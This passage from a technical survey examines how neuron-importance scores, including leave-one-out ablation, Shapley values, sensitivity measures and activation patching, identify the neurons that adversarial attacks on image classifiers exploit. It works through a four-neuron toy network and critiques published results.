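The choice can change a neuron's score completely. Suppose that the four neurons' averages over benign images of both classes are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. The margins after each removal are then:

| Neuron removed | Benign image, zero | Benign image, average | Attacked image, zero | Attacked image, average |
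|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 4.5 | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| h1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −6.8 | −3.8 |
| h2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| h3 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| h4 | 4.5 | 2.5 | −1.8 | −3.8 |

When removed neurons are set to their average activation instead of zero, the benign prediction stays correct without h1, and no single removal corrects the attacked one. On the benign image, the score for h3 changes sign: h3 opposes A when compared with zero, but it is less active than usual, so replacing it with its average lowers the margin. h4 now gets a score on that image because its inactivity is evidence for A, and replacing it with its average lowers the margin by 2.0. Replacing a neuron with zero therefore measures what its signal adds, while replacing it with its average measures how much the prediction depends on the neuron behaving differently from usual.

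*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers average or resampled values to zeros because they delete only the information that varies between inputs and keep the network closer to its usual state. However, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that fixing units in image classifiers at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero, so they used zero. Zero may have done less damage because their networks replaced negative values with zero in every layer except the last, which made it a common value for a unit.

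Setting the other neurons to zero can also make a group of neurons look better at producing a prediction than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components of a language model that were supposed to produce a prediction and replaced the rest. The model kept its prediction in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero and in 3% when it was resampled. Zeroing the rest also removes components that lower the right answer's logit, as zeroing h3 does in the four-neuron network, so that logit can end up higher than in the intact model. The same caution applies to defences that keep the supposedly important neurons and mask the others.

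### Why one removal at a time is not enough

Leave-one-out scores fail when neurons can substitute for each other. Suppose h1 in the four-neuron network consisted of two identical neurons, each with an activation of 1 and the same weights as before. On the benign image, removing one would lower the margin to 1.5, and removing both would lower it to −1.5. If $V$ records only whether the answer is right, each of the two scores zero, although the prediction depends on the pair.

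*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed pairs of units from a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Removing both units of one pair made the network misclassify more than half of the images of one digit, but it classified those same images correctly when either unit was removed alone.

Redundancy can also affect conclusions about which kinds of neurons matter. Morcos and colleagues compared how selectively a unit responds to one class with the damage from removing it. The rank correlation was 0.095 on handwritten digits, where selective units were no more important than others, and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, where they were less important. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes that later tests, which removed many units together, suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial, and it attributes the disagreement to redundancy. It also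 warns that removing a unit from a trained network shows only the effect on a network that learned its task with that unit, and that a network trained without it might have done equally well.

The opposite error occurs when two neurons are useful only together. Removing either one loses the whole benefit, so each gets full credit for it, and their scores add up to twice the actual benefit.

### The Shapley value

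Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, address both problems with a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The players here are the neurons, and the proceeds are the network's performance. A neuron's score is its average effect on performance over every possible set $S$ of other neurons that could be present:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

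The binomial coefficient gives each set size the same total weight. Equivalently, if we put the neurons back into an empty network one by one, the Shapley value of neuron $i$ is the change in performance when it goes in, averaged over all possible orders. Whichever half of h1 goes in first makes the answer correct and the other adds nothing, so each gets a score of 1/2.

Ghorbani and Zou justify Shapley's formula with three requirements. A neuron that never changes performance, whichever others are present, must score zero. Two neurons that always have the same effect must have the same score. If the performance measure is the sum of two others, each neuron's score must be the sum of its scores on those two. Shapley's is the only formula that meets all three and divides the whole performance among the neurons.

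If a neuron adds the same amount to $V$ whichever other neurons are present, as with the margin in the four-neuron network, its leave-one-out score equals its Shapley value. The two scores differ when neurons interact, or when $V$ is a measure such as accuracy that turns sums into right and wrong answers. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) claims to prove that leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. The paper shows that the Shapley value gives the leave-one-out score a weight of only $1/n$, for $n$ players, and also includes the neuron's contributions to all the smaller sets. The conclusion is too strong because those contributions can all equal the leave-one-out score.

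The attacked image shows such a case. With zero as the replacement, the network answers A whenever h1 is present and h3 is absent. If $V$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the leave-one-out scores are 0 for h1 and −1 for h3, while the Shapley values are +0.5 and −0.5. Leave-one-out gives h1 zero because the full network's answer is already wrong. The Shapley value also covers the networks without h3, where the answer is correct only if h1 is present. Both methods give h4 zero, although it caused 24% of the fall in the margin, because removing it never changes whether the answer is correct. With the margin as $V$, h4 gets −2.0, so the choice of $V$ can matter as much as the choice of formula.

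### Estimating the scores for 17,216 filters

Ghorbani and Zou scored all 17,216 filters before the logits in Inception-v3, a convolutional network for the thousand classes of ImageNet. That is too many filters to compute the formula exactly. To remove a filter, they fixed its output at its average over a set of validation images. This keeps the average signal to the next layer unchanged, whereas setting the output to zero would not. They did not retrain the network after removing filters.

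To reduce the computation, they sample random orders, remove the filters one after another in each order, and average each filter's effect. They also stop each run once accuracy falls below a threshold and count the effect of all further removals as zero. Removing about 10% of the filters in random order is enough to destroy Inception-v3's accuracy, so stopping early skips more than 90% of the work.

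The third is a bandit algorithm, a method for deciding which of many uncertain quantities to measure next. The aim is to find the 100 highest-scoring filters without measuring the rest precisely. The algorithm tracks a confidence interval for each filter's score and keeps sampling only the filters whose interval contains the current 100th-highest score. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, it needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and the two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.988.

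The fragility that makes early stopping possible also lowers the scores of redundant filters. Removing a filter can add to its score only while at least nine tenths of the network is in place. If two filters can replace each other, removing one matters only when the other is already gone, which is the case about 5% of the time, on average, in a network that still works. Each would therefore get roughly a twentieth of the score of an equally useful filter with no substitute, whereas the two halves of h1 each got a half. Neuron Shapley still gives redundant neurons some credit, unlike leave-one-out, but in a large network it may rank them very low.

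### Which filters benign accuracy depends on

With benign accuracy as $V$, removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters didn't change the accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou computed the scores on half of the ImageNet validation images and tested them on the other half, so the scores were not simply fitted to the test images.

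Removing 30 filters chosen by Shapley value reduced accuracy to chance. When filters were chosen by conductance, a gradient score that adds up credit along a path from a baseline image, it took about twice as many. This favours the Shapley value, but the comparison is uneven. The test measures the accuracy lost by removing filters, which is what Shapley values estimate. Conductance estimates each filter's share of an output, and here it was computed from only 100 images.

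Many of the top 100 filters are in early layers, where they respond to features such as light and dark or vertical stripes. Removing them probably ruins predictions for most classes because every later layer uses the same basic information. Their high ranking shows that the network depends on them, but it is weak evidence that they favour one class over another.

To find filters that matter for particular classes, Ghorbani and Zou used the share of a class's images that the network recognised as $V$, and excluded the fifth of filters most important to overall accuracy. These class-specific filters were more common in deep layers. Removing 40 of them sharply reduced recognition of the class without changing overall accuracy. For carousels, removing the top 10 filters reduced recognition to 20%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing the same numbers of filters chosen by conductance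 reduced it to 64% and 40%. However, each class had only 25 test images, so 8% is two images.

On 100 machines, Ghorbani and Zou needed 21 hours for the Shapley values and 19 for conductance, but they calculated conductance separately for each filter. With the rearrangement by Shrikumar and colleagues, 100 images and 50 steps would take only 5,000 gradients for all the filters together, compared with Ghorbani and Zou's own count of about 46 million.

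### Which filters an attack uses

The same method can score a filter's contribution to an attack. Ghorbani and Zou attacked the validation images with PGD, in 30 steps and with an l-infinity limit of 16/255, to make the network label each image as a randomly chosen wrong class. They then set

$$V = \text{attack success rate} - \text{accuracy on benign images}$$

so that a high score marks a filter that helps the attack more than it helps benign predictions.

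Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unattacked images fell from 74% to 67%. When filters were chosen by conductance, the same reduction required removing 20 and left accuracy on unattacked images at 53.2%. An attack succeeds when the network predicts one chosen class out of a thousand, so random guessing would also give a 0.1% success rate. The low rate alone therefore doesn't show that the network recovered the right answers. Ghorbani and Zou report that it did for a large portion of the attacked images, which is better evidence that removing these filters can restore correct predictions.

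The result doesn't show that the modified network is robust. The researchers made the adversarial examples for the original network, and they acknowledge that the modified network is still vulnerable to a new white-box attack designed with knowledge of which filters are missing. Attacks developed on other networks, without access to this one, succeeded 37% less often on average after the removal. The 16 filters were important to this set of adversarial examples, but an attacker could cause wrong answers without them.

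A similar repair reduced errors that no attacker had caused. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters of a network that guesses gender from photographs of faces, using accuracy on a balanced set of faces as $V$, and removed those with the most negative scores. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, while accuracy on the original test data fell only slightly.

### What a correlation of 0.3 implies

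Ghorbani and Zou found a rank correlation of only 0.3 between the filters' adversarial scores and their scores for benign accuracy. Few other studies directly compare a ranking from benign inputs with one that takes an attack into account. Taken at face value, the low correlation means that the benign ranking alone would have given a defender little idea which 16 filters to remove.

The correlation is harder to interpret than it seems because benign accuracy is part of both scores. By the additivity requirement, a filter's adversarial score equals its contribution to attack success minus its contribution to benign accuracy. If the two contributions were unrelated, the subtraction would make the correlation negative. The positive correlation therefore suggests that filters that help benign predictions also tend to help the attack, and that the correlation between the two contributions is above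 0.3. This is plausible, since an attacker can only steer the network to a chosen class if the network can still recognise that class. The subtraction argument is exact for an ordinary correlation and approximate for a rank correlation.

The evidence doesn't support a clean division between filters that carry correct predictions and filters that attacks exploit. It also doesn't support Chen and colleagues' view that attacks mainly use tail neurons, the ones ranked lowest on benign images. But it doesn't refute that view, because they rank neurons separately for each image by their effect on one class, while these scores average over all images and classes. A neuron could have a stable role for images of cats and still have an unremarkable average score.

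Sampling noise may partly explain the low correlation. Most filters score close to zero, and the bandit algorithm by design leaves their scores imprecise, so their order is partly random. Ghorbani and Zou don't say whether the correlation covers all the filters, or report how well two independent estimates of the same score agree on Inception-v3. Without that figure, we can't tell how far 0.3 is below the highest correlation the noise would allow.

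The results also come from one network and one attack, so they may not generalize. Inception-v3 was trained normally, and an adversarially trained network might use its filters more consistently. The attack targeted random classes, whereas an untargeted attack usually pushes an image towards a similar class and may rely on other filters. The perturbation limit of 16/255 is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, and a weaker attack might change the benign ranking less. The scores concern filters that help the attack succeed, so they don't show whether a benign ranking correctly identifies the neurons that an attack suppresses.

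### Other choices of what to measure

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, tried to predict vulnerable neurons without using attacked inputs. They added small random noise to benign images, used the resulting change in the network's loss as $V$, and set the activations of removed neurons to zero. They call the neurons with the highest Shapley values excitable. On 500 pairs of handwritten nines, the altered images that caused errors generally activated more excitable neurons than the benign versions. This is some evidence that noise can reveal neurons involved in errors, but it is a correlation, and random noise doesn't push neurons in the coordinated way that an attack does.

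In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues instead look for neurons whose contributions differ between faulty and benign behaviour. They estimate Shapley values with Deep SHAP, a faster approximation that builds on DeepLIFT, then adjust the weights of those neurons rather than removing them. For adversarial attacks, the method's combined score for repair and retained accuracy was up to 5.78% better than that of the strongest general method they compared. The repaired networks typically lost less than 2% of benign accuracy. Methods of this kind don't have to guess an attack's targets from benign inputs, but the defender needs examples of the fault first.

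### How few neurons are critical

Work from 2025 and 2026 has found small critical sets of neurons in much larger networks. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to a model's input, ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed, and set them to zero one after another until the model failed. They measured failure by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. Zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to raise perplexity at least tenfold. In the 72-billion-parameter model, zeroing 3 of more than 1.1 billion neurons raised it from about 10 to 22,400, and the model scored zero on all seven benchmarks.

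These neurons act together, as their tests on a model with four critical neurons show:

| Neurons zeroed in Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

Leave-one-out scores would not reveal this, since the largest of the four is an increase in perplexity of about 0.6. Gradient size was also a poor guide to which neurons matter. Qin and colleagues zeroed up to 1,000 neurons with the largest gradients or activations in three models with about 70 billion parameters, and perplexity rose only modestly. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) combined gradients with activations and did find small critical sets in models that process images and text, so the failure may lie in using either measure alone.

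Zeroing these neurons seems to disrupt signals that the whole model relies on, not just the evidence for one answer. Qin and colleagues found that the same neurons were critical whatever text they used, in several languages and after further training. A perplexity above a million is also worse than choosing words at random, so the damaged model must strongly favour wrong ones. These results depend on replacing the neurons' values with zero, and using an average instead might do much less damage.

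Training also affects how heavily a network relies on a few neurons. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, computed Shapley values for handwritten-digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons. When training penalised large weights, removing the top 40 neurons reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy only to 50%. Ghorbani and Zou likewise found that a network trained with dropout, which switches off random filters during training, withstood removals better, although removing its top 30 filters still ruined its performance.

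Dixit and colleagues also scored the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral 8x7B. An expert is a large block of neurons that the model uses for only some words. Removing the single most important expert cut average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, whereas removing the 70 experts least important to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14% on a set of school mathematics problems. Scoring just these 256 experts took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

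In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed individual weights, rather than whole neurons, from image classifiers. Only about a quarter of the 10% of weights with the largest values were also among the 10% whose removal most affected CIFAR-10 accuracy. But they caution that this importance ranking is itself unreliable in large networks, where removing one weight changes accuracy by little more than noise.

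A small critical set may also matter only for some inputs. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) changed a few high-scoring neurons and measured accuracy on different groups of examples. It concluded that these neurons mainly stored memorised examples from minority groups and contributed little to overall generalisation. Average accuracy over a whole test set can hide the effect of such neurons, including any that determine the few predictions an attacker could most easily change.

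## Comparing neurons before and after an attack

A ranking of neurons based on benign images is in effect a prediction of which neurons an attack will use. The most direct way to check it is to run the same image through the network with and without the perturbation and record how each neuron responds. Studies that have done this broadly agree that attacks weaken the neurons that support the right answer and strengthen those that support the wrong one. It is unclear how much this agreement means, because any successful attack would produce part of this pattern.

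### Suppression and enhancement

Chen and colleagues compared the influence of neurons in VGG19 on 500 benign CIFAR-10 images and on attacked versions of the same images, using the 512-neuron layer that their defence uses. Under several attacks, the front neurons lost influence and the tail neurons gained it, while the remaining neurons changed little. They concluded that attacks in general work by suppressing front neurons and enhancing tail neurons.

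The paper shows this result in a plot of influences rescaled from 0 to 1, without numbers, so the size of the shift is unclear. The perturbations may also have been large, since the paper's list of settings gives PGD an l-infinity limit of 0.3 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, more than nine times the usual 8/255.

Kulkarni and Weng took five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, listed the neurons most important to each class, and attacked the images with 50 steps of PGD. They then measured the average change in activation, as a percentage of its original value, separately for attacks that changed the prediction and attacks that didn't. The first column gives each network's training method.

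| Network | Successful attack: true class's neurons | Successful attack: wrong class's neurons | Failed attack: true class's neurons | Failed attack: other classes' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | −17.8% | +15.8% | −51.0% | −19.9% |
| NuAT | −62.7% | +56.9% | −84.8% | −6.6% |
| OAAT | −21.5% | +20.3% | −52.4% | −14.4% |
| DAJAT | −44.8% | +46.6% | −39.8% | +5.1% |
| TRADES-AWP | −19.8% | +23.3% | −13.4% | +13.4% |
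| Average | −33.3% | +32.6% | −48.3% | −4.5% |

Successful attacks lowered the true class's neurons and raised the wrong class's in all five networks. The neurons of the other eight classes and those that weren't important to any class changed by less than 3%.

Kulkarni and Weng say that failed attacks lowered the activations of all neurons, but this is only true on average. In two of the five networks, failed attacks raised the activations of the other classes' neurons. In one of these, TRADES-AWP, they also raised the activations of the unimportant neurons.

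The true class's neurons fell further on average when the attack failed than when it succeeded, although this held in only three of the networks. Suppression of the true class therefore doesn't seem to explain why some attacks succeed and others fail. The rise in the wrong class's neurons is a better candidate, but the comparison exaggerates it. For a successful attack, the table reports only the wrong class that won. No wrong class wins in a failed attack, so the table averages over all nine, which could hide a rise in the strongest one. Averaging the successful attacks in the same way reduces their +32.6% to about +4%. The two groups also contain different images, since attacks tend to fail on images that started with a large margin.

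*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) described attacks as both promoting and suppressing activations before either study. Bau and colleagues (2020) used Network Dissection, which labels each neuron with the visual concept it responds to. Kulkarni and Weng report that Bau and colleagues observed the effects of an attack aimed at a chosen class. It lowered the peak activations of neurons whose concepts were related to the original class, raised those of neurons whose concepts were related to the target class, and changed neurons with unrelated concepts less. Kulkarni and Weng used average changes instead because a few images can determine a peak. They grouped neurons by class to avoid having to decide which concepts belong to which class.

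### How much of the pattern is arithmetic

If a layer feeds the logits directly, a successful attack has to produce some version of this pattern. Let $w_{n,c}$ be the weight from neuron $n$ to class $c$, and $\Delta a_n$ the change in the neuron's activation. Suppose that the true class $y$ leads the eventual wrong class $\hat{y}$ by $m$ on the benign image. The prediction can change to $\hat{y}$ only if

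$$\sum_n (w_{n,y} - w_{n,\hat{y}})\,\Delta a_n < -m$$

The neurons' total support for the true class must therefore fall relative to their support for the wrong one. In earlier layers, the same reasoning holds only approximately and uses gradients instead of weights.

The inequality leaves open how an attack succeeds, and the experiments help answer that. An attack could succeed entirely by raising support for the wrong class, or entirely by lowering support for the true one. It could work through the few neurons that rank highest for each class, or through small changes in hundreds of others. Kulkarni and Weng's results suggest that attacks on adversarially trained networks both raise support for the wrong class and lower support for the true one, and that the top-ranked neurons are involved. The results do not show what share of the lost margin passes through those neurons, because a percentage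 change in activation gives no information about the weights.

Some of the pattern would also appear without an attack. A neuron that ranks high for cats is by construction active on pictures of cats and less active on pictures of dogs. Replacing a cat picture with an ordinary dog picture would therefore make the cat neurons less active and the dog neurons more active. Comparing attacked images with benign images of the class that the network mistakes them for could show which changes are specific to attacks, but neither study reports this comparison.

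Choosing neurons for their extreme scores could also produce the pattern that Chen and colleagues describe, through regression to the mean. If an attack merely shuffled the influence scores at random, then on average the five highest-ranked neurons would score lower, the five lowest-ranked would score higher, and the ones in between would hardly change. Ranking the neurons on one set of benign images and testing them on another would show how large this effect is without any attack.

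Chen and colleagues also provide some evidence that an attack can succeed without producing the pattern. To test their defence, they built an attack designed to change the prediction while keeping every neuron's influence close to its benign value. On VGG19, as they ran more iterations of the attack, the neurons' influence first approached and then exceeded the benign level, and the attack succeeded more often against the defence.

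### The label changes during the attack

Kulkarni and Weng fix each class's list of neurons in advance and then measure plain activations, so their measure doesn't depend on the prediction. The formula for neuron influence, however, uses the predicted class, which a successful attack changes.

The four-neuron network separates the two effects. The second row below keeps the benign image and changes only the class the score refers to.

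| Neuron influence | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign image, scored for A | 0.065 | 0 | −0.016 | 0 |
| Benign image, scored for B | −0.065 | 0 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Attacked image, scored for A | 0.064 | 0 | −0.103 | −0.043 |
| Attacked image, scored for B | −0.064 | 0 | 0.103 | 0.043 |

Scoring neurons for the predicted label means comparing the first row with the last. The score of the front neuron, h1, falls and that of the tail neuron, h3, rises, as Chen and colleagues report. But changing the label reverses the sign of every score even without an attack. The label change accounts for the whole fall in h1's score, because the attack halves h1's activation but roughly doubles the softmax factor in the score, so these two effects roughly cancel.

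The attack exploits the tail neuron, h3, by raising its activation, which makes its influence on A more negative. If we score neurons for A both before and after the attack, h3's score therefore falls from −0.016 to −0.103. It rises only if we switch the label to B. With more than two classes, switching the label doesn't simply reverse the signs, but neurons that support the new class still tend to gain and those that support the old one tend to lose.

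It is unclear whether the published comparison held the label fixed. The paper's description uses the correct label, but its formula uses the predicted one. The pseudocode follows the formula and takes an unknown, possibly attacked image as input. According to an appendix, influence depends on the label, but the test there compares benign images of different classes.

We would expect the tail neurons' influence to rise if the label had switched, but there are other possible explanations. Gradients change in a deep network, and regression to the mean also pushes the tail upwards. If the attack leaves the network almost certain of the wrong class, saturation also raises the tail by shrinking all influences, positive and negative, towards zero. Rescaling the plot could hide or distort this shrinkage. Scoring both versions of each image for the true class, using the margin instead of confidence,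 would remove the label and softmax effects.

The same problem affects a second result in the paper. Chen and colleagues compared the five most influential neurons on a benign image with the five on its attacked version after applying a defence. With their own defence, the overlap was around 75%, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either list. Defences with a higher overlap generally corrected more attacks, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that the front neurons had resumed their role. But once an image is correctly classified again, the score refers to the right class again. This alone makes the old neurons more likely to return to the top of the list, so the overlap may partly reflect how many images were corrected.

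### Neuron sensitivity

A simpler measure ignores classes altogether and asks how far each neuron moves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, take $N$ benign images $x_i$ and their adversarial versions $x'_i$ and compute

$$s_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{d_n}\left\lVert A_n(x_i) - A_n(x'_i)\right\rVert_1$$

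Here $A_n$ is the neuron's grid of values and $d_n$ is the number of values in it. The double bars sum the absolute differences at each position. A pattern that moves from one corner of the image to another therefore counts as a change, even though the channel average that Chen and colleagues use would stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues call the highest-scoring neurons in each layer "sensitive". They found that attacks aimed at different classes disturb much the same neurons in the early layers but different ones in the late layers. This makes sense, since early layers respond to edges and textures that all classes share. The finding suggests that dividing neurons into those for the right class and those for the wrong class is mainly useful near the output.

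Zhang and colleagues measured how perturbations grow by dividing each neuron's change by its benign output. In an ordinary VGG-16 attacked at the usual budget, the average relative change among sensitive neurons was 1.18 in the tenth convolutional layer and 1.88 in the thirteenth. In an adversarially trained network, it was 0.42 and 0.66. The ratio jumped after each ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, and reached 15.83 after the last one in the ordinary network. They conclude that ReLUs amplify the perturbation. However, a ReLU also leaves many neurons with benign outputs close to zero, and dividing by such small numbers inflates the ratio. For h4, which rises from 0 to 0.5, the ratio would be infinite.

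### Why a sensitive neuron need not matter

A change in a neuron's activation affects the prediction only through the weights that follow. If the attack had raised h2 from 1 to 5, h2 would have been by far the most sensitive neuron in the four-neuron network, but it would still have added equal amounts to both logits, so the margin would not have changed. Large changes in two neurons can also cancel each other out.

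A neuron can also look sensitive simply because its activations are on a large scale. If we multiply h1's output by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, h1's sensitivity is ten times higher, but the network makes the same predictions on every image.

Zhang and colleagues tested how closely a neuron's sensitivity tracks its importance. They attacked images to make the network predict a chosen class, then calculated each last-layer neuron's contribution to that class by multiplying its activation on the attacked image by its weight to the class. The rank correlation between contribution and sensitivity averaged 0.428 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, ranging from 0.36 to 0.53. It exceeded 0.40 for more than half of a set of 200 ImageNet classes. Sensitive neurons therefore tend to contribute more to the wrong answer, but there are many exceptions.

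The moderate correlation may understate the link, because the contribution leaves out suppressed neurons. In the four-neuron network, the contributions to B on the attacked image are −1 for h1, 0.5 for h2, 3.2 for h3 and 1.5 for h4. Their rank correlation with sensitivity is 0.4, close to the published figure. It is not higher mainly because h1 changes a lot but ranks last in contribution, since it supports A. Ranking the neurons by sensitivity gives the same order as ranking them by their effect on the margin.

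A second comparison in the paper is hard to interpret. It measures the similarity between the list of the most sensitive neurons and the list of the most important ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other. The average similarity on CIFAR-10 was 0.554, but under the paper's formula, two lists of equal length with no neurons in common would score 0.5. The lowest reported value, 0.46, is below that minimum, so the calculation may have differed from the formula.

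A comparison by Chen and colleagues bears more directly on whether benign images are enough. They picked the five front and five tail neurons from 100 benign images, and the ten neurons that a sensitivity-based defence picks from 100 attacked ones. They report that more than 60% of their neurons were also selected by that defence and another one. Two random sets of ten from 512 neurons would overlap by only about 2%. This supports the idea that a benign ranking can find neurons that attacks disturb. A large activation scale could explain some of the overlap, because neuron influence multiplies by the activation and so also tends to pick out strongly active neurons.

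### How far a neuron would have to move

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, use the word sensitivity for something else: the smallest change in one neuron's output that would change the prediction if everything else stayed the same. For a neuron that feeds the logits directly, this is

$$\Delta_n = \frac{z_y - z_{\hat{y}}}{w_{n,\hat{y}} - w_{n,y}}$$

A neuron with a small value is sensitive. The calculation needs only the benign image and requires no assumptions about the attack. When there are two classes, the numerator is the same for every neuron on a given image, so ranking neurons by sensitivity is the same as ranking them by the size of the margin's gradient.

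In the four-neuron network, h4 needs the smallest change, +1.125. Like internal influence, this measure therefore picks out h4 without accounting for whether any image within the budget could move it that far. Suri and Evans noticed this problem in a layer of 512 neurons, where roughly the hundred least sensitive ones hardly varied across the dataset, so no input was likely to produce the required change.

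The two kinds of sensitivity complement each other. Zhang and colleagues measure how far a neuron moves, and Suri and Evans how far it would have to. Dividing the first by the second, with signs, gives the fraction of the margin that the attack removes through that neuron:

| Neuron | Change under the attack | Change needed to flip the prediction alone | Fraction of the margin removed |
|---|---|---|---|
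| h1 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.67 |
| h2 | 0 | No change is enough | 0 |
| h3 | +1.1 | +1.5 | 0.73 |
| h4 | +0.5 | +1.125 | 0.44 |
| Total | | | 1.84 |

With two classes and a linear last layer, the prediction flips exactly when the total exceeds 1. No neuron reaches 1 alone, so this attack works only because several move together. Rescaling a neuron changes both measures but not the fraction. A defender could calculate the third column in advance, but would need the attack to calculate the second.

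This distinction helps explain what adversarial training does. Zhang and colleagues found that it made neurons much less sensitive by their definition. Suri and Evans found that the distribution of their own measure looked similar in ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training may therefore work mostly by limiting how far neurons move, rather than by increasing how far they can move before the prediction changes. The evidence is thin, since Suri and Evans plotted rescaled values, which could hide a difference in the overall size of the originals.

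### Training less sensitive neurons

Each definition led to a training method. Zhang and colleagues start from an ordinary network and choose the most sensitive 10% of neurons in its later layers. They then fine-tune those layers on a sum of two losses. One is the usual adversarial training loss, and the other penalises the chosen neurons for responding differently to a benign image and its attacked version. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network, they report the following accuracies:

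| Training | Unaltered images | Under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| Adversarial, stabilising a random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| Adversarial, stabilising all neurons | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial, stabilising the sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% |

The choice of neurons seems to matter, because stabilising random ones made the network slightly worse than adversarial training alone. But the gain from choosing well was only 2.2 percentage points, and only 1.6 points on the 200 ImageNet classes (from 11.4% to 13.0%). These tests used only ten steps of PGD, and a stronger attack could reduce or remove such small gains.

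Choosing the neurons again after every round of training gave 39.4% accuracy under PGD, which was no improvement. Sensitive neurons found once in an ordinary network were therefore good enough targets even after training had changed the network. This suggests that the ranking is fairly stable, but it was computed from attacked images and so provides little evidence about rankings from benign ones.

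Suri and Evans first tried to make the network more robust by removing sensitive neurons, but removing the most sensitive fifth lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. They then tried to make the network depend less on these neurons. Maximising the smallest $\Delta_n$ didn't work, because the network could increase it by inflating its logits or shrinking its weights. They settled on two penalties, one on the largest differences between a neuron's weights to different classes and the other on neurons that supply a large share of the difference between two logits. Neither requires attacked images, so training takes almost no longer than usual.

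On CIFAR-10, the network classified 92.9% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.0% for ordinary training and 78.3% for a network adversarially trained against attacks like PGD. PGD at 8/255 succeeded on 49.5% of images against the first network and 50.7% against the adversarially trained one. But the first network was more vulnerable when Suri and Evans ran attacks that each aimed at one sensitive neuron. When they tried 16 neurons per image, at least one of these attacks succeeded on 66.9% of images, compared with 47.9% for the adversarially trained network.

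The PGD figure therefore overstates the new network's robustness. On the other three CIFAR-10 networks, the 16 attacks did no better than PGD, as expected, since they ignore most of the network. They did better than PGD on the new network, which suggests that the penalties made the loss less useful to PGD without removing the weakness.

### Measuring change without an attack

Comparing activations and computing Zhang and colleagues' score both require adversarial examples, so the results depend on the attack that produced them. Pu, Song and Wang (2025) try to avoid this dependence in *NCCR* with a measure called the neuron cover change rate. They record the outputs of selected neurons, add small random noise to the image, and measure how much the outputs change. The name comes from neuron coverage, an earlier measure of the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold.

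They compared an ordinary network with two adversarially trained ones of the same design, using ten sets of noisy images of handwritten digits and ten from CIFAR-10. The ordinary network had clearly higher change rates on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% and the other two networks' accuracy to 47.19% and 47.32%. The measure separated a network with no robustness from two that had some, but three networks are too few to show that it can rank networks by robustness. Some images also had change rates on the ordinary network as low as those typical of the robust ones.

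This extends the link between stable neurons and robust networks to random noise, but it doesn't identify which neurons an attack will use. The rate combines the changes in all the selected neurons into one number, and it depends on the scale of their outputs, as Zhang and colleagues' measure does. Noise also spreads through a network differently from an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' ordinary VGG-16, the relative change under PGD grew from layer to layer, but under random noise it peaked in the third layer, dropped suddenly and then grew again. A neuron that reacts strongly to noise may therefore play little part in an attack, and Pu and colleagues don't compare the effects of noise and attacks on individual neurons.

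## Swapping activations between benign and attacked runs

Activation swapping, usually called activation patching, tests which of the changes an attack causes in neurons alter the prediction. Recording the changes alone doesn't show this. The researcher runs the network on a benign image and on its attacked version, saves the activations from one run, and copies some of them into the other run. If the prediction changes, the copied activations were enough to change it, given the state of the rest of the network.

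Adversarial examples suit activation patching well because a benign image and its attacked version show the same object in the same place and differ only in the perturbation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends pairs of inputs that differ only in the property under study, because a swap can reveal only neurons that respond to the difference.

### The two directions on the four-neuron network

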